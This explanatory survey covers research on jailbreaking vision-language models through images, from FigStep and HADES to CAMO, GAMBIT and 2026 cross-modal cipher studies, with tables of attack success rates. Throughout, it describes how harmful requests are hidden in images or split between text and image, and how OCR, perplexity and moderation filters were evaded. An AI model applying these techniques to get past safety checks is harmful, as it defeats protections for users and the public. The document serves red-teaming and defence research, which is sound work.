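When OpenAI released image input for GPT-4, it warned in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023) that text-based searches for jailbreaks stop working once the attacker moves the text into an image. To test the model, OpenAI turned a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It also trained the model on harmful requests in which web pictures replaced the two most telling phrases, such as a knife for "kill", so that the model would learn to refuse when the text and image are each harmless alone. OpenAI also ran uploaded images through OCR and scored the extracted text with its moderation tools. With these measures in place, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests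 for illicit advice in an internal test, and every request in a set of screenshots made from text it was supposed to refuse.

### FigStep and the empty list

That November, *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) moved the entire request into the picture. Its software rewords the request as the heading of a list, prints it above a few empty numbered lines, and adds a typed message asking the model to fill in the items. In the lemon case, the picture would contain a heading about baking a lemon cake, and the typed message would mention neither lemons nor baking. The attack is black-box and takes a single message, and the software prepared 50 attacks in under a minute.

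The researchers had GPT-4 write 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics, and named the set SafeBench. They judged the responses by hand and counted FigStep as successful on a question if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. Across six open VLMs, FigStep succeeded on 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were asked in plain text.

The averages combine very different cases. One version of MiniGPT-4 already answered 83.4% of the plain questions, so FigStep could add little. CogVLM answered only 8.2% of them, mainly because it handled text-only messages badly, often replying that the image did not contain the information when there was no image. The most informative case is a MiniGPT-4 model built on Llama 2, which had thorough safety training in text. On seven topics, including illegal activity, hate speech and fraud, FigStep raised the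 success rate from 5% to 77%. On the other three topics (legal, financial and health advice), the rate rose from 67% to 96%, but the model had evidently never learned to refuse most of those questions.

Gong and colleagues attribute the attack's success to safety training that covers text but not images, which is a form of mismatched generalization. To test this, they presented 50 of the questions in several forms:

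| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Plain question in an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep's image with no typed message | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The same words worked much better with the heading in an image than with everything typed, which supports the researchers' explanation. But putting the plain question in an image lowered the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 32% to zero, so the attack also needed the task of completing a list. Gong and colleagues think this task leads the model to continue the content instead of deciding whether to answer a question. As with CipherChat, the headline figure is for a combination of techniques.

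The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, these formed separate clusters when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were in FigStep's format. This fits the idea that the models failed to detect the harm. In CogVLM, however, the representations overlapped in every format, so the comparison can't explain why FigStep worked on that model.

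FigStep demands much less of a model than a cipher does. On 150 questions that the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 had always refused in plain text, CipherChat succeeded at most 4% of the time, depending on the topic, and FigStep between 38% and 86%. A small model that can't converse in Morse code may still read large print. Reading ability does limit the attack, though. When the researchers wrote the headings by hand, the success rate fell only from 72% to 64% on LLaVA-1.5, but from 72% to 22% on MiniGPT-4. (An automated judge produced these figures, and it was stricter than the human one.)

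FigStep was weaker against OpenAI's models. On 50 questions, with ten attempts per question, it succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4V, compared with 18% for plain text. On GPT-4o, the rates were 48% for FigStep and 28% for plain text. These results are consistent with OpenAI's perfect score on screenshots, because the company tested different requests and FigStep adds the list task.

Gong and colleagues believe OpenAI's OCR check was blocking many of the images, so they tried two ways around it. Printing the text in almost the same colour as the background raised the success rate on GPT-4V to 52%. Splitting the key phrase across three images, as "lemon" might be split into "le", "mo" and "n", raised it to 70%. This second method, a splitting attack carried out in images, also used different typed instructions, so evading OCR may not account for the whole gain.

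### A key word, a picture or both

Other researchers left most of the request in the typed text and moved only the key phrase into an image. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,680 questions on 13 topics, with three images for each question: the key phrase in print, a picture of it made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the two together. The typed question refers to the image instead of using the phrase.

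On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the printed phrase accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. The last column is the average without the five topics on politics, law, finance and health, where the model already answered between 79% and 95% of the plain questions.

| Form of the request | All 13 topics | 8 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question, no image | 41.0% | 11.4% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 16.1% |
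| Printed phrase | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Picture and printed phrase | 72.1% | 55.6% |

A picture is a vaguer clue than a word. A photograph of a lemon could stand for "lemon", "citrus" or "fruit", and abstract phrases are even harder to draw. The comparison also put the pictures at a slight disadvantage, because the typed question told the model to look for a phrase in the image even when the image contained none.

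Liu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that several seemed safe only because they had misread the image or answered off topic. IDEFICS, for example, produced few harmful answers because its responses were often irrelevant. The researchers therefore recorded refusals separately from successful attacks. None of the models had both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate.

The researchers also tried adding an instruction to refuse unsafe questions. On a smaller version of the benchmark, this cut the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 77% to 16%, though it helped other models less. When Gong and colleagues added an instruction to check the image for harmful text, FigStep's success rate on a larger LLaVA-1.5 model stayed at 92%. The results might conflict because FigStep had five attempts at each question, or because its typed message contains no unsafe-sounding question.

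Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, built a three-stage attack called HADES. The first stage prints the key word and replaces it in the typed text with a reference to the image. The second adds a generated picture related to the request, which GPT-4 makes more harmful over five rounds by rewriting the instructions to the image generator. The third adds a patch of visual noise that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with agreement. Computing the noise requires the weights of a VLM, so the full attack is not black-box, and the researchers ran only the first two stages on commercial models. They used 750 instructions on five topics, with these average success rates:

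| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text plus an image of the key word | 65.6% | 34.4% | 1.7% |
| Key word only in the image | 58.1% | 51.3% | 3.2% |
| Generated picture added | 78.5% | 71.6% | 15.1% |
| Visual noise added | 90.3% | – | – |

Removing the word from the typed text helped the attack on the two commercial models but hindered it on LLaVA-1.5. The researchers suggest that LLaVA-1.5 sometimes misread the printed text and had little text-based safety training for the attack to bypass. They expect the attack to become more effective as models get better at reading images.

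Their preliminary tests suggest that some of an image attack's effect comes from the mere presence of an image, rather than from hiding words. Adding a blank image to harmful instructions written in plain text raised the success rate from 26% to 54% on LLaVA-1.5 and from zero to 23% on Gemini Pro Vision, but barely changed it on GPT-4V. One possible cause is that training a language model to use images weakens its earlier safety training. In line with this, open models in which that training changed more of the language model's weights tended to be less safe.

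Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that when they paired harmful questions with unrelated photographs, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers about as rarely as it did with no image, at 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. The results may differ because the two groups used different questions and judges, or because a blank square affects a model differently from a photograph.

### Images matched to the encoder

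In all the attacks so far, a person looking at the image can see the word or the object. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, removed even that. They started from a harmless picture, or from a blank or random one, and altered its pixels until the vision encoder produced almost the same vectors for it as for a harmful target image. If *E* is the encoder and *B* the set of allowed images, the software looks for

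$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_{x\in B}\lVert E(x)-E(x_{\text{target}})\rVert_2$$

At each step, the method measures the distance between the two sets of vectors, calculates which pixel changes would reduce it, and adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction. This took 10 to 15 minutes on one modest graphics processor. In the lemon version, the finished picture might look like a beach to a person, but the language model would receive the vectors of a lemon.

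The attacker needs the encoder's weights for this calculation, whereas FigStep only requires uploading an image. But the attacker doesn't need the language model, and many VLMs use a published encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, unchanged. Shayegani and colleagues tested two open models of this kind. With a printed word, a photograph or both as the target, three human judges counted 85% to 87% of attempts on LLaVA as successful, and 60% to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers warn that LLaMA-Adapter V2 is not necessarily safer, since it understands images less well.

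They also tried matching the picture to CLIP's vector for the harmful words themselves, which CLIP computes with a separate text encoder. That worked less than 1% of the time. CLIP places texts and images in different regions of its vector space, so a picture with a text's vector probably resembles no image the model has learned to interpret.

### What the filters receive

A filter that reads only the typed text fares about equally badly against all four methods, but the images differ a great deal in what they reveal:

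| Method | Typed text | Image | Text that OCR can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | A request to complete a list | A heading about lemon cake | The whole request |
| MM-SafetyBench, printed phrase | "How do I bake a cake with this?" | The word "lemon" | The key word |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | The same question | A picture of a lemon | None |
| HADES | The same question | The word and a picture, sometimes with noise | The key word |
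| Jailbreak in Pieces | The same question | An apparently unrelated picture | None |

FigStep puts the request in an image but hardly disguises it. Reading it requires no key or puzzle-solving, and an ordinary OCR program read the text in 89% of Gong and colleagues' images, although moderation tools then flagged less than half of the recovered text. FigStep is only a weak form of cross-modal obfuscation, because the image reveals the request without the typed text. When the image instead supplies a key word missing from the typed question, a filter has to put the word back into the question before it can judge either. Jailbreak in Pieces uses images that contain no word to find, though a filter that used the same encoder should detect a lemon just as the model does.

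HADES's second stage makes the picture itself more harmful, which gives a filter more to detect. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that most multimodal test sets relied on openly harmful images, which make attacks easier to detect, and called for subtler ones. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels its test cases by how well the text and the image each conceal the harm.

### The same attacks in 2026

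Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested the older attacks on six recent models for comparison with four new ones of their own. They used requests from HarmBench and three AI judges, and counted only clear, useful answers as successes. When the judges disagreed with no majority, the lowest score stood. These are the best-of-five rates:

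| Model | FigStep | HADES | Printed phrase | Generated picture | Picture and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 22.2% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 13.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 11.0% | 33.3% | 48.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 32.0% | 37.7% | 56.3% | 60.8% |

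FigStep still worked on nearly half the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, with single-attempt success rates of 33.0% and 37.0%. On the other four models it succeeded at most about a tenth of the time. HADES averaged 13.2% and did well only on the smaller Qwen model. Azulay and colleagues call the older attacks "either weak or model-selective".

A model's developer and size don't easily explain which of these attacks work on it. The two Qwen models come from the same company, yet FigStep worked far better on the larger one and HADES on the smaller. If one of these attacks fails on a model, an attacker has good reason to try the others.

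FigStep's average success rate here is 22%, against 82.5% in 2023, but the difference does not measure how much safer models have become, because SafeBench included requests for professional advice that many models answer freely, and the 2026 judges used a stricter standard for success. Azulay and colleagues also give no rates for the same requests in plain text, so the image may have contributed little to some of the successes on the Qwen models.

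In the 2026 results, the generated picture worked better than the printed phrase on all six models, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues had found on LLaVA-1.5. Newer models are probably better at working out what a picture stands for, and their developers may have trained them to refuse harmful text in images. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both would favour attackers who leave no readable word in the picture.

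## Clues divided between text and image (CAMO)

OCR can read the word "lemon" in a screenshot, and an image-captioning model can name the fruit in a photograph. An attacker can get around both by typing some of the word's letters and putting the rest in an image. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack, CAMO (Cross-modal Adversarial Multimodal Obfuscation), in *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. They are a different group from the one that developed ArtPrompt.

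### How CAMO divides a word

CAMO removes some letters from the sensitive words in a request and places them in an image, each beside a number. The typed text contains the request with gaps and a few simple sums. The answer to each sum is the number beside the letter that the model should take from the image.

In the lemon case, the typed question might be "How do I bake a ??mon cake?", with the sums 2 + 3 and 1 + 1. The image would show "2: E" and "5: L". The model solves the sums to get 5 and 2, finds the matching letters L and E in the image, and fills the gaps to make "lemon".

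CAMO is a splitting attack that puts one piece in the text and the other in the image. As with split words, it gets past a filter that scores each piece separately if neither piece scores above the filter's threshold. The image easily stays below the threshold, because two numbered letters could belong to many words. The text may exceed it, because a filter might guess the word without the image, as hardly any word but "lemon" fits "??mon cake". In one published example, the typed text asks for a video game that glorifies war and is missing only five letters of the words "violence against". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can often complete a partly masked word, which makes the attack easier to carry out but weakens the disguise.

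CAMO is a black-box attack that needs only one message. Its prompts averaged 179 tokens, while bijection learning uses tens of thousands to teach a model a new cipher.

### Success rates on five models

The researchers used AdvBench-M, which groups harmful requests into eight topics with about 30 requests each. They tried each request once and limited answers to 500 tokens. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10 for harm, and a rating above 5 counted as a success. The plain requests never succeeded on any model. The averages in this table weight each topic equally, and the last column shows results for FigStep, which prints the whole request in the image.

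| Model | CAMO, lowest topic | CAMO, highest topic | CAMO, average | FigStep, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.45% | 53.33% | 28.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.48% | 71.88% | 59.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.48% | 81.82% | 58.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 56.67% | 96.97% | 78.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.33% | 90.00% | 73.4% | 44.6% |

The paper's headline success rates are 81.82% on GPT-4.1-nano and 96.97% on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Both are for requests about hacking, CAMO's best topic against each model. They match 27 and 32 successes out of 33. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 66% to 91%, and this doesn't account for the selection of the best topic. The paper's discussion attributes the 96.97% to Qwen2.5-VL, but its results table lists it under the older Qwen2-VL.

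CAMO succeeded about half as often on GPT-4o, the strongest model the researchers scored, as on the smaller GPT-4o mini. On requests about suicide, CAMO succeeded against GPT-4o once in 29 attempts. GPT-4o can presumably solve the puzzle at least as well as GPT-4o mini, so it probably refused more often, although the paper doesn't count refusals separately from misreadings. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models are always more vulnerable to disguised requests.

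Two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, appear only in example conversations. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't accept images, so its example must have used a text-only version of the attack. In one GPT-4.1-mini example, the hidden request is for a racist website. The model gives steps that would suit any website, such as choosing a domain name, and at one point describes the site's aim as raising awareness of racism. The paper presents this as a successful attack. It leaves tests on reasoning models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 to future work.

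### The claim of 100% evasion

Jiang and colleagues report that every CAMO prompt they tested got past a perplexity filter, an OCR-based scan and OpenAI's moderation tool. Each check received a different part or version of the attack:

| Check | What it received | What it did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Typed text | The image and the answer |
| OCR-based scan | Text extracted from the image | The typed question and the answer |
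| OpenAI's moderation tool | A text-only version, with the letters typed out | Any image, and the answer |

None of the checks read text and image together, and none read the model's answer.

The perplexity filter used a small Qwen model and averaged over the whole text. CAMO's prompts had an average log-perplexity of 3.07, against 3.47 for the undisguised harmful questions (perplexities of about 22 and 32). Jain and colleagues, whose method the researchers followed, had set their threshold so that plain harmful requests would pass. CAMO prompts are usually more predictable than those requests, so they pass too. This shows that the prompts don't look like gibberish, but not that CAMO has hidden anything, because the plain questions would also pass.

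For the scan, OCR software extracted the text from each image and Llama 2 7B judged whether it was toxic. In the lemon case, Llama would have received "2: E" and "5: L". Even a perfect judge could not find a question about cake in those clues, so the 100% pass rate follows from the attack's design.

The scan also did not cover the picture behind the letters. In a separate test, the researchers placed the same letters on pictures related to the harmful request, on unrelated pictures and on blank backgrounds. One related picture showed someone retrieving a weapon. For GPT-4.1-nano, the success rates with related pictures are identical to the main results, so the 81.82% figure apparently comes from related pictures. A filter that examined the pictures might have flagged some of them.

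The moderation test is the most informative of the three because the tool received every clue in a single text and still flagged nothing. However, it would have had to solve the puzzle to recover the request. The researchers also don't report how many of the plain questions the tool would have flagged, and moderation tools had missed more than half of FigStep's undisguised requests. The test used the text-only version of CAMO, which succeeds less often than the version with an image, so the perfect evasion rate and the highest success rates come from different versions of the attack.

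An output classifier might have detected the attack more easily, because in the war game example GPT-4.1-mini began its reply by writing out the decoded request in plain English.

### How much the image adds

The text-only version of CAMO closely resembles the word puzzles in PUZZLED. On GPT-4o mini, it succeeded on 44.6% of requests on average, about three-quarters of the 59.6% success rate when the letters were in an image.

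The text-only version also did better than DRA, an earlier attack that disguises words in text and has the model reconstruct them. DRA averaged 32.9%. Jiang and colleagues report a lead over DRA of 20 to 30 percentage points, but the average lead in their results is 12 points.

Putting the letters in an image raised the success rate on all eight topics, by 3 to 30 percentage points. The gain was smallest on hacking, the topic of the headline figures, where successes rose from 15 to 16 out of 33. The cause of the gains is unclear. Safety training may cover puzzles in images less well than puzzles in text, or any image may make a model less likely to refuse, as Li and colleagues' test with blank images suggested. Sending the text-only puzzle with a blank image would help separate these explanations.

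The researchers also removed other parts of the attack one at a time. These are average success rates over four topics on GPT-4o mini:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 57.8% |
| No arithmetic | 54.6% |
| No image | 47.6% |
| No puzzle story around the request | 43.8% |
| No list of harmful words to guide the masking | 34.4% |

Choosing the right words to hide mattered most. On requests about explosives, removing the word list lowered the success rate from 60% to 13%. Removing the arithmetic made little difference, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that such reasoning distracts the model from safety.

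Other results suggest that models read the letters in the image. When the software hid more letters in each word, the success rate on GPT-4.1-nano for requests about drugs rose from 23% to 71%. Longer gaps make a word harder to guess, so the success rate would probably have fallen if the model had relied on guessing. The background seemed to matter less. Over four topics, the success rate averaged 56% with related pictures, 51% with blank backgrounds and 66% with unrelated pictures. The paper acknowledges that its experiments do not establish how much the image contributes when the text alone gives enough clues. Sending the masked text without the letters in the image would show how often the model can work out the words from the text alone.

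In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish images that only wrap a hidden message from images that the request depends on. They count an image as essential only if a text-only model still can't complete the harmful task after reading a detailed description of the image. A diagram of a lemon press with the question "How do I put this together?" might qualify, because the answer depends on how the parts fit. CAMO's image is only a wrapper, because typing out its letters would lose nothing the puzzle needs.

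Zhang and colleagues argue that simple defences stop wrapper attacks once they expose the hidden text. CAMO's text is harder to expose than FigStep's because OCR recovers only loose letters, which a filter must still combine with the typed question. An attack avoids this weakness entirely if its image is an essential part of the request rather than a wrapper for text. The researchers' own attack of this kind used technical drawings and floor plans, with a conversation of several messages for each request. It succeeded on 46.3% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.8% to GPT-5, compared with 8.4% and 0.6% for asking directly.

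### Related attacks

Multi-Modal Linkage, an earlier attack, puts a disguised request in the image and the instructions for decoding it in the text, whereas CAMO divides the word itself between the two. The image might show the lemon question in mirror writing, while the text explains how to reverse it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the attack in *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*. They designed it for models such as GPT-4o, and say older attacks often fail on these models because those attacks expose too much harmful content.

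*Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, describes an attack that hides data in an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, then asks the model to extract it. For comparison, the group also tested Multi-Modal Linkage, allowing five attempts per request and counting only the most harmful answers as successes. Two versions of Multi-Modal Linkage succeeded on between 66% and 74% of requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL when filters checked the text and the image. Without the filters, the success rate on Gemini was 93%. The image filter let through 73% of the images and the text filter 98% of the texts, so the disguised request in the image was easier to detect than the decoding instructions in the text.

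GAMBIT cuts a harmful picture into tiles, shuffles them, and can leave the key word out of the typed question. The prompt presents the task as a contest that the model is losing and must solve the puzzle to win. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *GAMBIT* best-of-five success rates of 85.87% on GPT-4o, 92.13% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.33% on OpenAI's o4-mini. They conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable to the attack, but o4-mini is a reasoning model and was by far the most resistant of the eight they tested. Llama Guard 3 judged whether answers were safe or unsafe.

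Hiding the key word made GAMBIT less effective. On self-harm requests to GPT-4o, it succeeded 75.33% of the time with the word hidden and 88% with it visible. On both topics where the researchers compared hidden and visible words, the visible-word results match the main results, so GAMBIT's headline rate for GPT-4o may come from prompts that did not hide the word. Adding the game to the shuffled picture raised the success rate on self-harm requests from 41% to 69%, before the software began revising failed prompts.

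Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning*, criticise attacks that combine text and image in a single, fixed step. They argue that an odd puzzle with no other purpose is a sign of an attack, and that developers can train a model to recognise this sign. Their cross-modal entanglement attack rewrites a request as a chain of indirect questions and moves some of the things the request mentions into an ordinary-looking picture. To ask about lemon cake, a user might send a drawing of a kitchen table and ask what bakers make with "the object to the left of the jug". Other objects in the picture serve as decoys. The prompt also presents the task as an exam, with a marking scheme that rewards detailed answers.

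This attack's success rates, also best-of-five, ranged from 84% to 100% across nine models, including 96% on GPT-4.1 and 84% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer chains of clues raised the success rate but lowered the harm scores of the answers, a drop the researchers attribute to the effort of decoding.

Here too, much of the effect came from the text. On GPT-4.1, the indirect wording succeeded 66% of the time with no picture, while dividing the request between text and picture without that wording succeeded 42% of the time. The exam setting alone succeeded 24% of the time. Yan and colleagues tested each part separately and then all three together, so their results don't show how much the picture adds to a request already worded indirectly.

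Newer models vary widely in how well they resist multimodal attacks. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes tests that used a separate set of 1,100 attacks for each strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to 38% of the attacks in one set and 53% in another, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 8% in one set.

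## The same cipher in text and in images

An image attack may succeed because of the image or because of the puzzle it contains. Jiang and colleagues partly separated the two by typing out CAMO's letters, but only on one model, GPT-4o mini. Azulay and colleagues presented a broader test at ICML 2026. They designed four image attacks and compared them with text versions on six recent vision-language models. They conclude that the models have a cross-modality alignment gap, meaning that safety training on text does not automatically protect a model when an image conveys the same harmful intent. The idea goes back at least to Shayegani and colleagues, who described their altered images as cross-modality attacks on alignment.

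### Four attacks and their text versions

The visual cipher uses two pictures. One is a legend that pairs symbols with words, so a star might stand for "lemon" and a triangle for "cake". The other shows the whole request as a row of symbols. In a typed message that contains none of the request, the user asks the model to write out the decoded sentence and then follow it. In the text version, nonsense words replace the symbols and the user types the legend, which might define "dorp" as "lemon". Both versions extend Handa and colleagues' word substitution from a few words to a sentence, and both leave the sensitive word readable in the legend.

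For the other three attacks, the researchers replaced up to four revealing phrases in each request with placeholders, as in "How do I bake an X1 cake?" The model has to work out from the images what X1 stands for.

In object replacement, image-editing software replaces the object in a scene with a harmless one. Separate pictures might show carrots hanging from a lemon tree, half a carrot on a citrus squeezer, and a slice of carrot on a glass of iced tea. The typed message says that a carrot has replaced X1, and the model can infer "lemon" from the surroundings.

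Text replacement, called "word replacement" here, does the same to printed words. The researchers collected book covers, film posters and similar images that contained the sensitive word, generated more when they found fewer than three, and replaced the word with the placeholder in each. A kitchen poster might read "When life gives you X1s, make X1ade". They compared both object and word replacement with the same text attack, which also replaces the sensitive phrases.

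An analogy riddle has three rows, each with an arrow between two items. The first row might pair a glass of orange juice with an orange, the second a glass of apple juice with an apple, and the third a glass of lemonade with a question mark. A language model wrote the riddles as descriptions of scenes. The researchers used these descriptions as the text version, and an image generator drew them for the image version.

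### Three judges and four labels

The requests came from HarmBench, and the cipher and riddle tests used 159 of them. Three models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each reply as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, and the majority label was final. All three agreed on 84.3% of replies. Most disagreements were about whether the target model had misunderstood the request or complied with it. Only 3.8% of disagreements involved refusals, so the refusal counts are more reliable than the success counts.

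Two of the three judges were also among the six models tested, so they graded their own replies, though neither could outvote the other two judges. A harmful answer still counted if the model refused afterwards. In one published example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave instructions for a crime and then declined to help, and all three judges labelled the reply full compliance.

In the main results, an attack counts as successful if at least one of five attempts works. The exception is the riddles, where each hidden concept had up to three alternative riddles and the attack counted as successful if any combination of them worked.

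### The large gap in one model

These are the success rates for the cipher:

| Model | Image, best of five | Text, best of five | Image, one attempt | Text, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 10.7% | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 86.8% | 62.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 84.9% | 62.3% | 58.5% |
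| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% | 15.1% | 8.2% | 7.5% |

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the image cipher succeeded on 65 of the 159 requests and the text cipher on 17, a difference far too large to be chance. The gap on Gemini 3 Flash was smaller, at 13 requests. On the other four models, the two versions were within four requests of each other, and the text version did slightly better on two of them.

With a single attempt, the ranking changes, and the image cipher has its widest lead on Gemini 3 Flash, at nearly 16 percentage points, compared with 11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the text cipher leads by 7.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 still stands out in relative terms, because using the image more than tripled the attack's success rate.

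An image cipher can clearly reveal a gap in safety training only where that training works on text. Gemini 3 Flash and the two Qwen models answered at least 84% of the requests in the text cipher, so their training had already failed without an image. The text cipher mostly failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes their results more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more vulnerable to the image version, while the other two resisted both versions about equally.

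The gap between the image and text versions on Claude Haiku 4.5 also depends on the topic. For cybercrime, the image cipher succeeded on 24 of 33 requests and the text cipher on two, a difference that accounts for almost half of the image cipher's extra successes. For misinformation, each version succeeded on nine of 27 requests.

It is also unclear how much the symbols contribute. FigStep, which uses no cipher, succeeded on 45.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, slightly more than the visual cipher. This model may be worse at refusing words it reads in a picture, whether or not they are in a legend. On Gemini 3 Flash, FigStep succeeded only 10.1% of the time, so the cipher matters a great deal there, but it works almost as well in typed text as in an image.

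### Refusing and misreading

In a lay summary for ICML, Azulay and colleagues report that the visual cipher had a 41% success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 and that the model "refused the matching text version 89% of the time". The 89% is 100% minus the text cipher's 10.7% success rate, so it is the share of requests for which all five attempts failed, whether or not the model refused.

This makes little practical difference for the text cipher, because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 95.2% of individual attempts and misunderstood only 0.6%. It would matter a lot for the image version, where the same subtraction would suggest that the model refused 59% of requests. It actually refused 45.8% of attempts and misunderstood another 37.2%.

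The paper's breakdown of replies helps separate a model's safety from its ability to read images. The last column below, calculated from that breakdown, gives refusals as a share of all replies except misunderstandings.

| Model and attack | Refused | Misunderstood | Partial answer | Full answer | Refused, excluding misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text cipher | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 96% |
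| Claude Haiku 4.5, image cipher | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, text cipher | 33.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 59.5% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, image cipher | 20.3% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 61.6% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text riddle | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, image riddle | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, text riddle | 27.1% | 38.1% | 1.0% | 33.8% | 44% |
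| Qwen3-VL-235B, image riddle | 12.4% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 42% |

Putting the cipher in an image more than tripled Claude Haiku 4.5's share of full answers, even though it made the cipher much harder to read. Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar shift. With images it refused less often but misread more often, and these changes almost cancelled out, leaving its success rates nearly equal for the text and image versions. The cipher therefore gives some evidence of a gap between text and images in a second model, which the success rates alone would not reveal.

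The riddles provide no such evidence. Both models refused fewer image riddles than text riddles, but apparently because they understood fewer of the image riddles. Excluding the riddles each model misunderstood, Qwen3-VL-235B refused text and image riddles at about the same rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused a larger share of the image riddles.

These adjusted rates are rough. A model may refuse an odd-looking puzzle without decoding it, and the requests it can read from an image may be easier or more obviously harmful than the rest.

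The researchers say many image attacks fail because the model misreads them, and they expect the attacks to become more effective as models' vision improves. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had read every visual cipher correctly and its other replies had kept the same proportions, it would have fully answered about 21% of attempts instead of 13.5%. But a model that reads images better might also recognise more of the harmful requests. In the riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused most of the requests it understood.

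### Where the text version did better

Image riddles did worse than text riddles on every model. The replacement attacks have no consistent winner. These are the reported success rates, best-of-five for the replacement attacks:

| Model | Text riddle | Image riddle | Text replacement | Object replaced in image | Word replaced in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
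| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 13.2% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.6% | 29.6% | 29.5% | 35.6% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.3% | 38.4% | 39.0% | 41.1% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 6.3% | 19.0% | 45.6% | 48.6% |

The text riddle succeeded on 63 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, two fewer than the visual cipher, so an attacker could do about as well against this model without an image. The model's safety training covers typed ciphers much better than typed riddles, which means the headline gap between 40.9% and 10.7% partly reflects the choice of puzzle.

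The researchers attribute the riddles' poor results in image form to models misunderstanding them. A drawing of a scene is vaguer than a description of it, and the model has to identify several scenes before it can look for the relation between them. In a separate analysis that used the most successful riddles for each request, the share of misunderstandings on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 25% with text to 60% with images. It rose by 14 percentage points on GPT-5.2 and by 26 and 30 points on the two Qwen models.

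Both replacement attacks worked better in images on the Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and better in text on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. On Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the object lowered the success rate and replacing the word raised it, but the counts are small, with 12 successes for text, six for replaced objects and 18 for replaced words, out of roughly 140 to 150 requests each.

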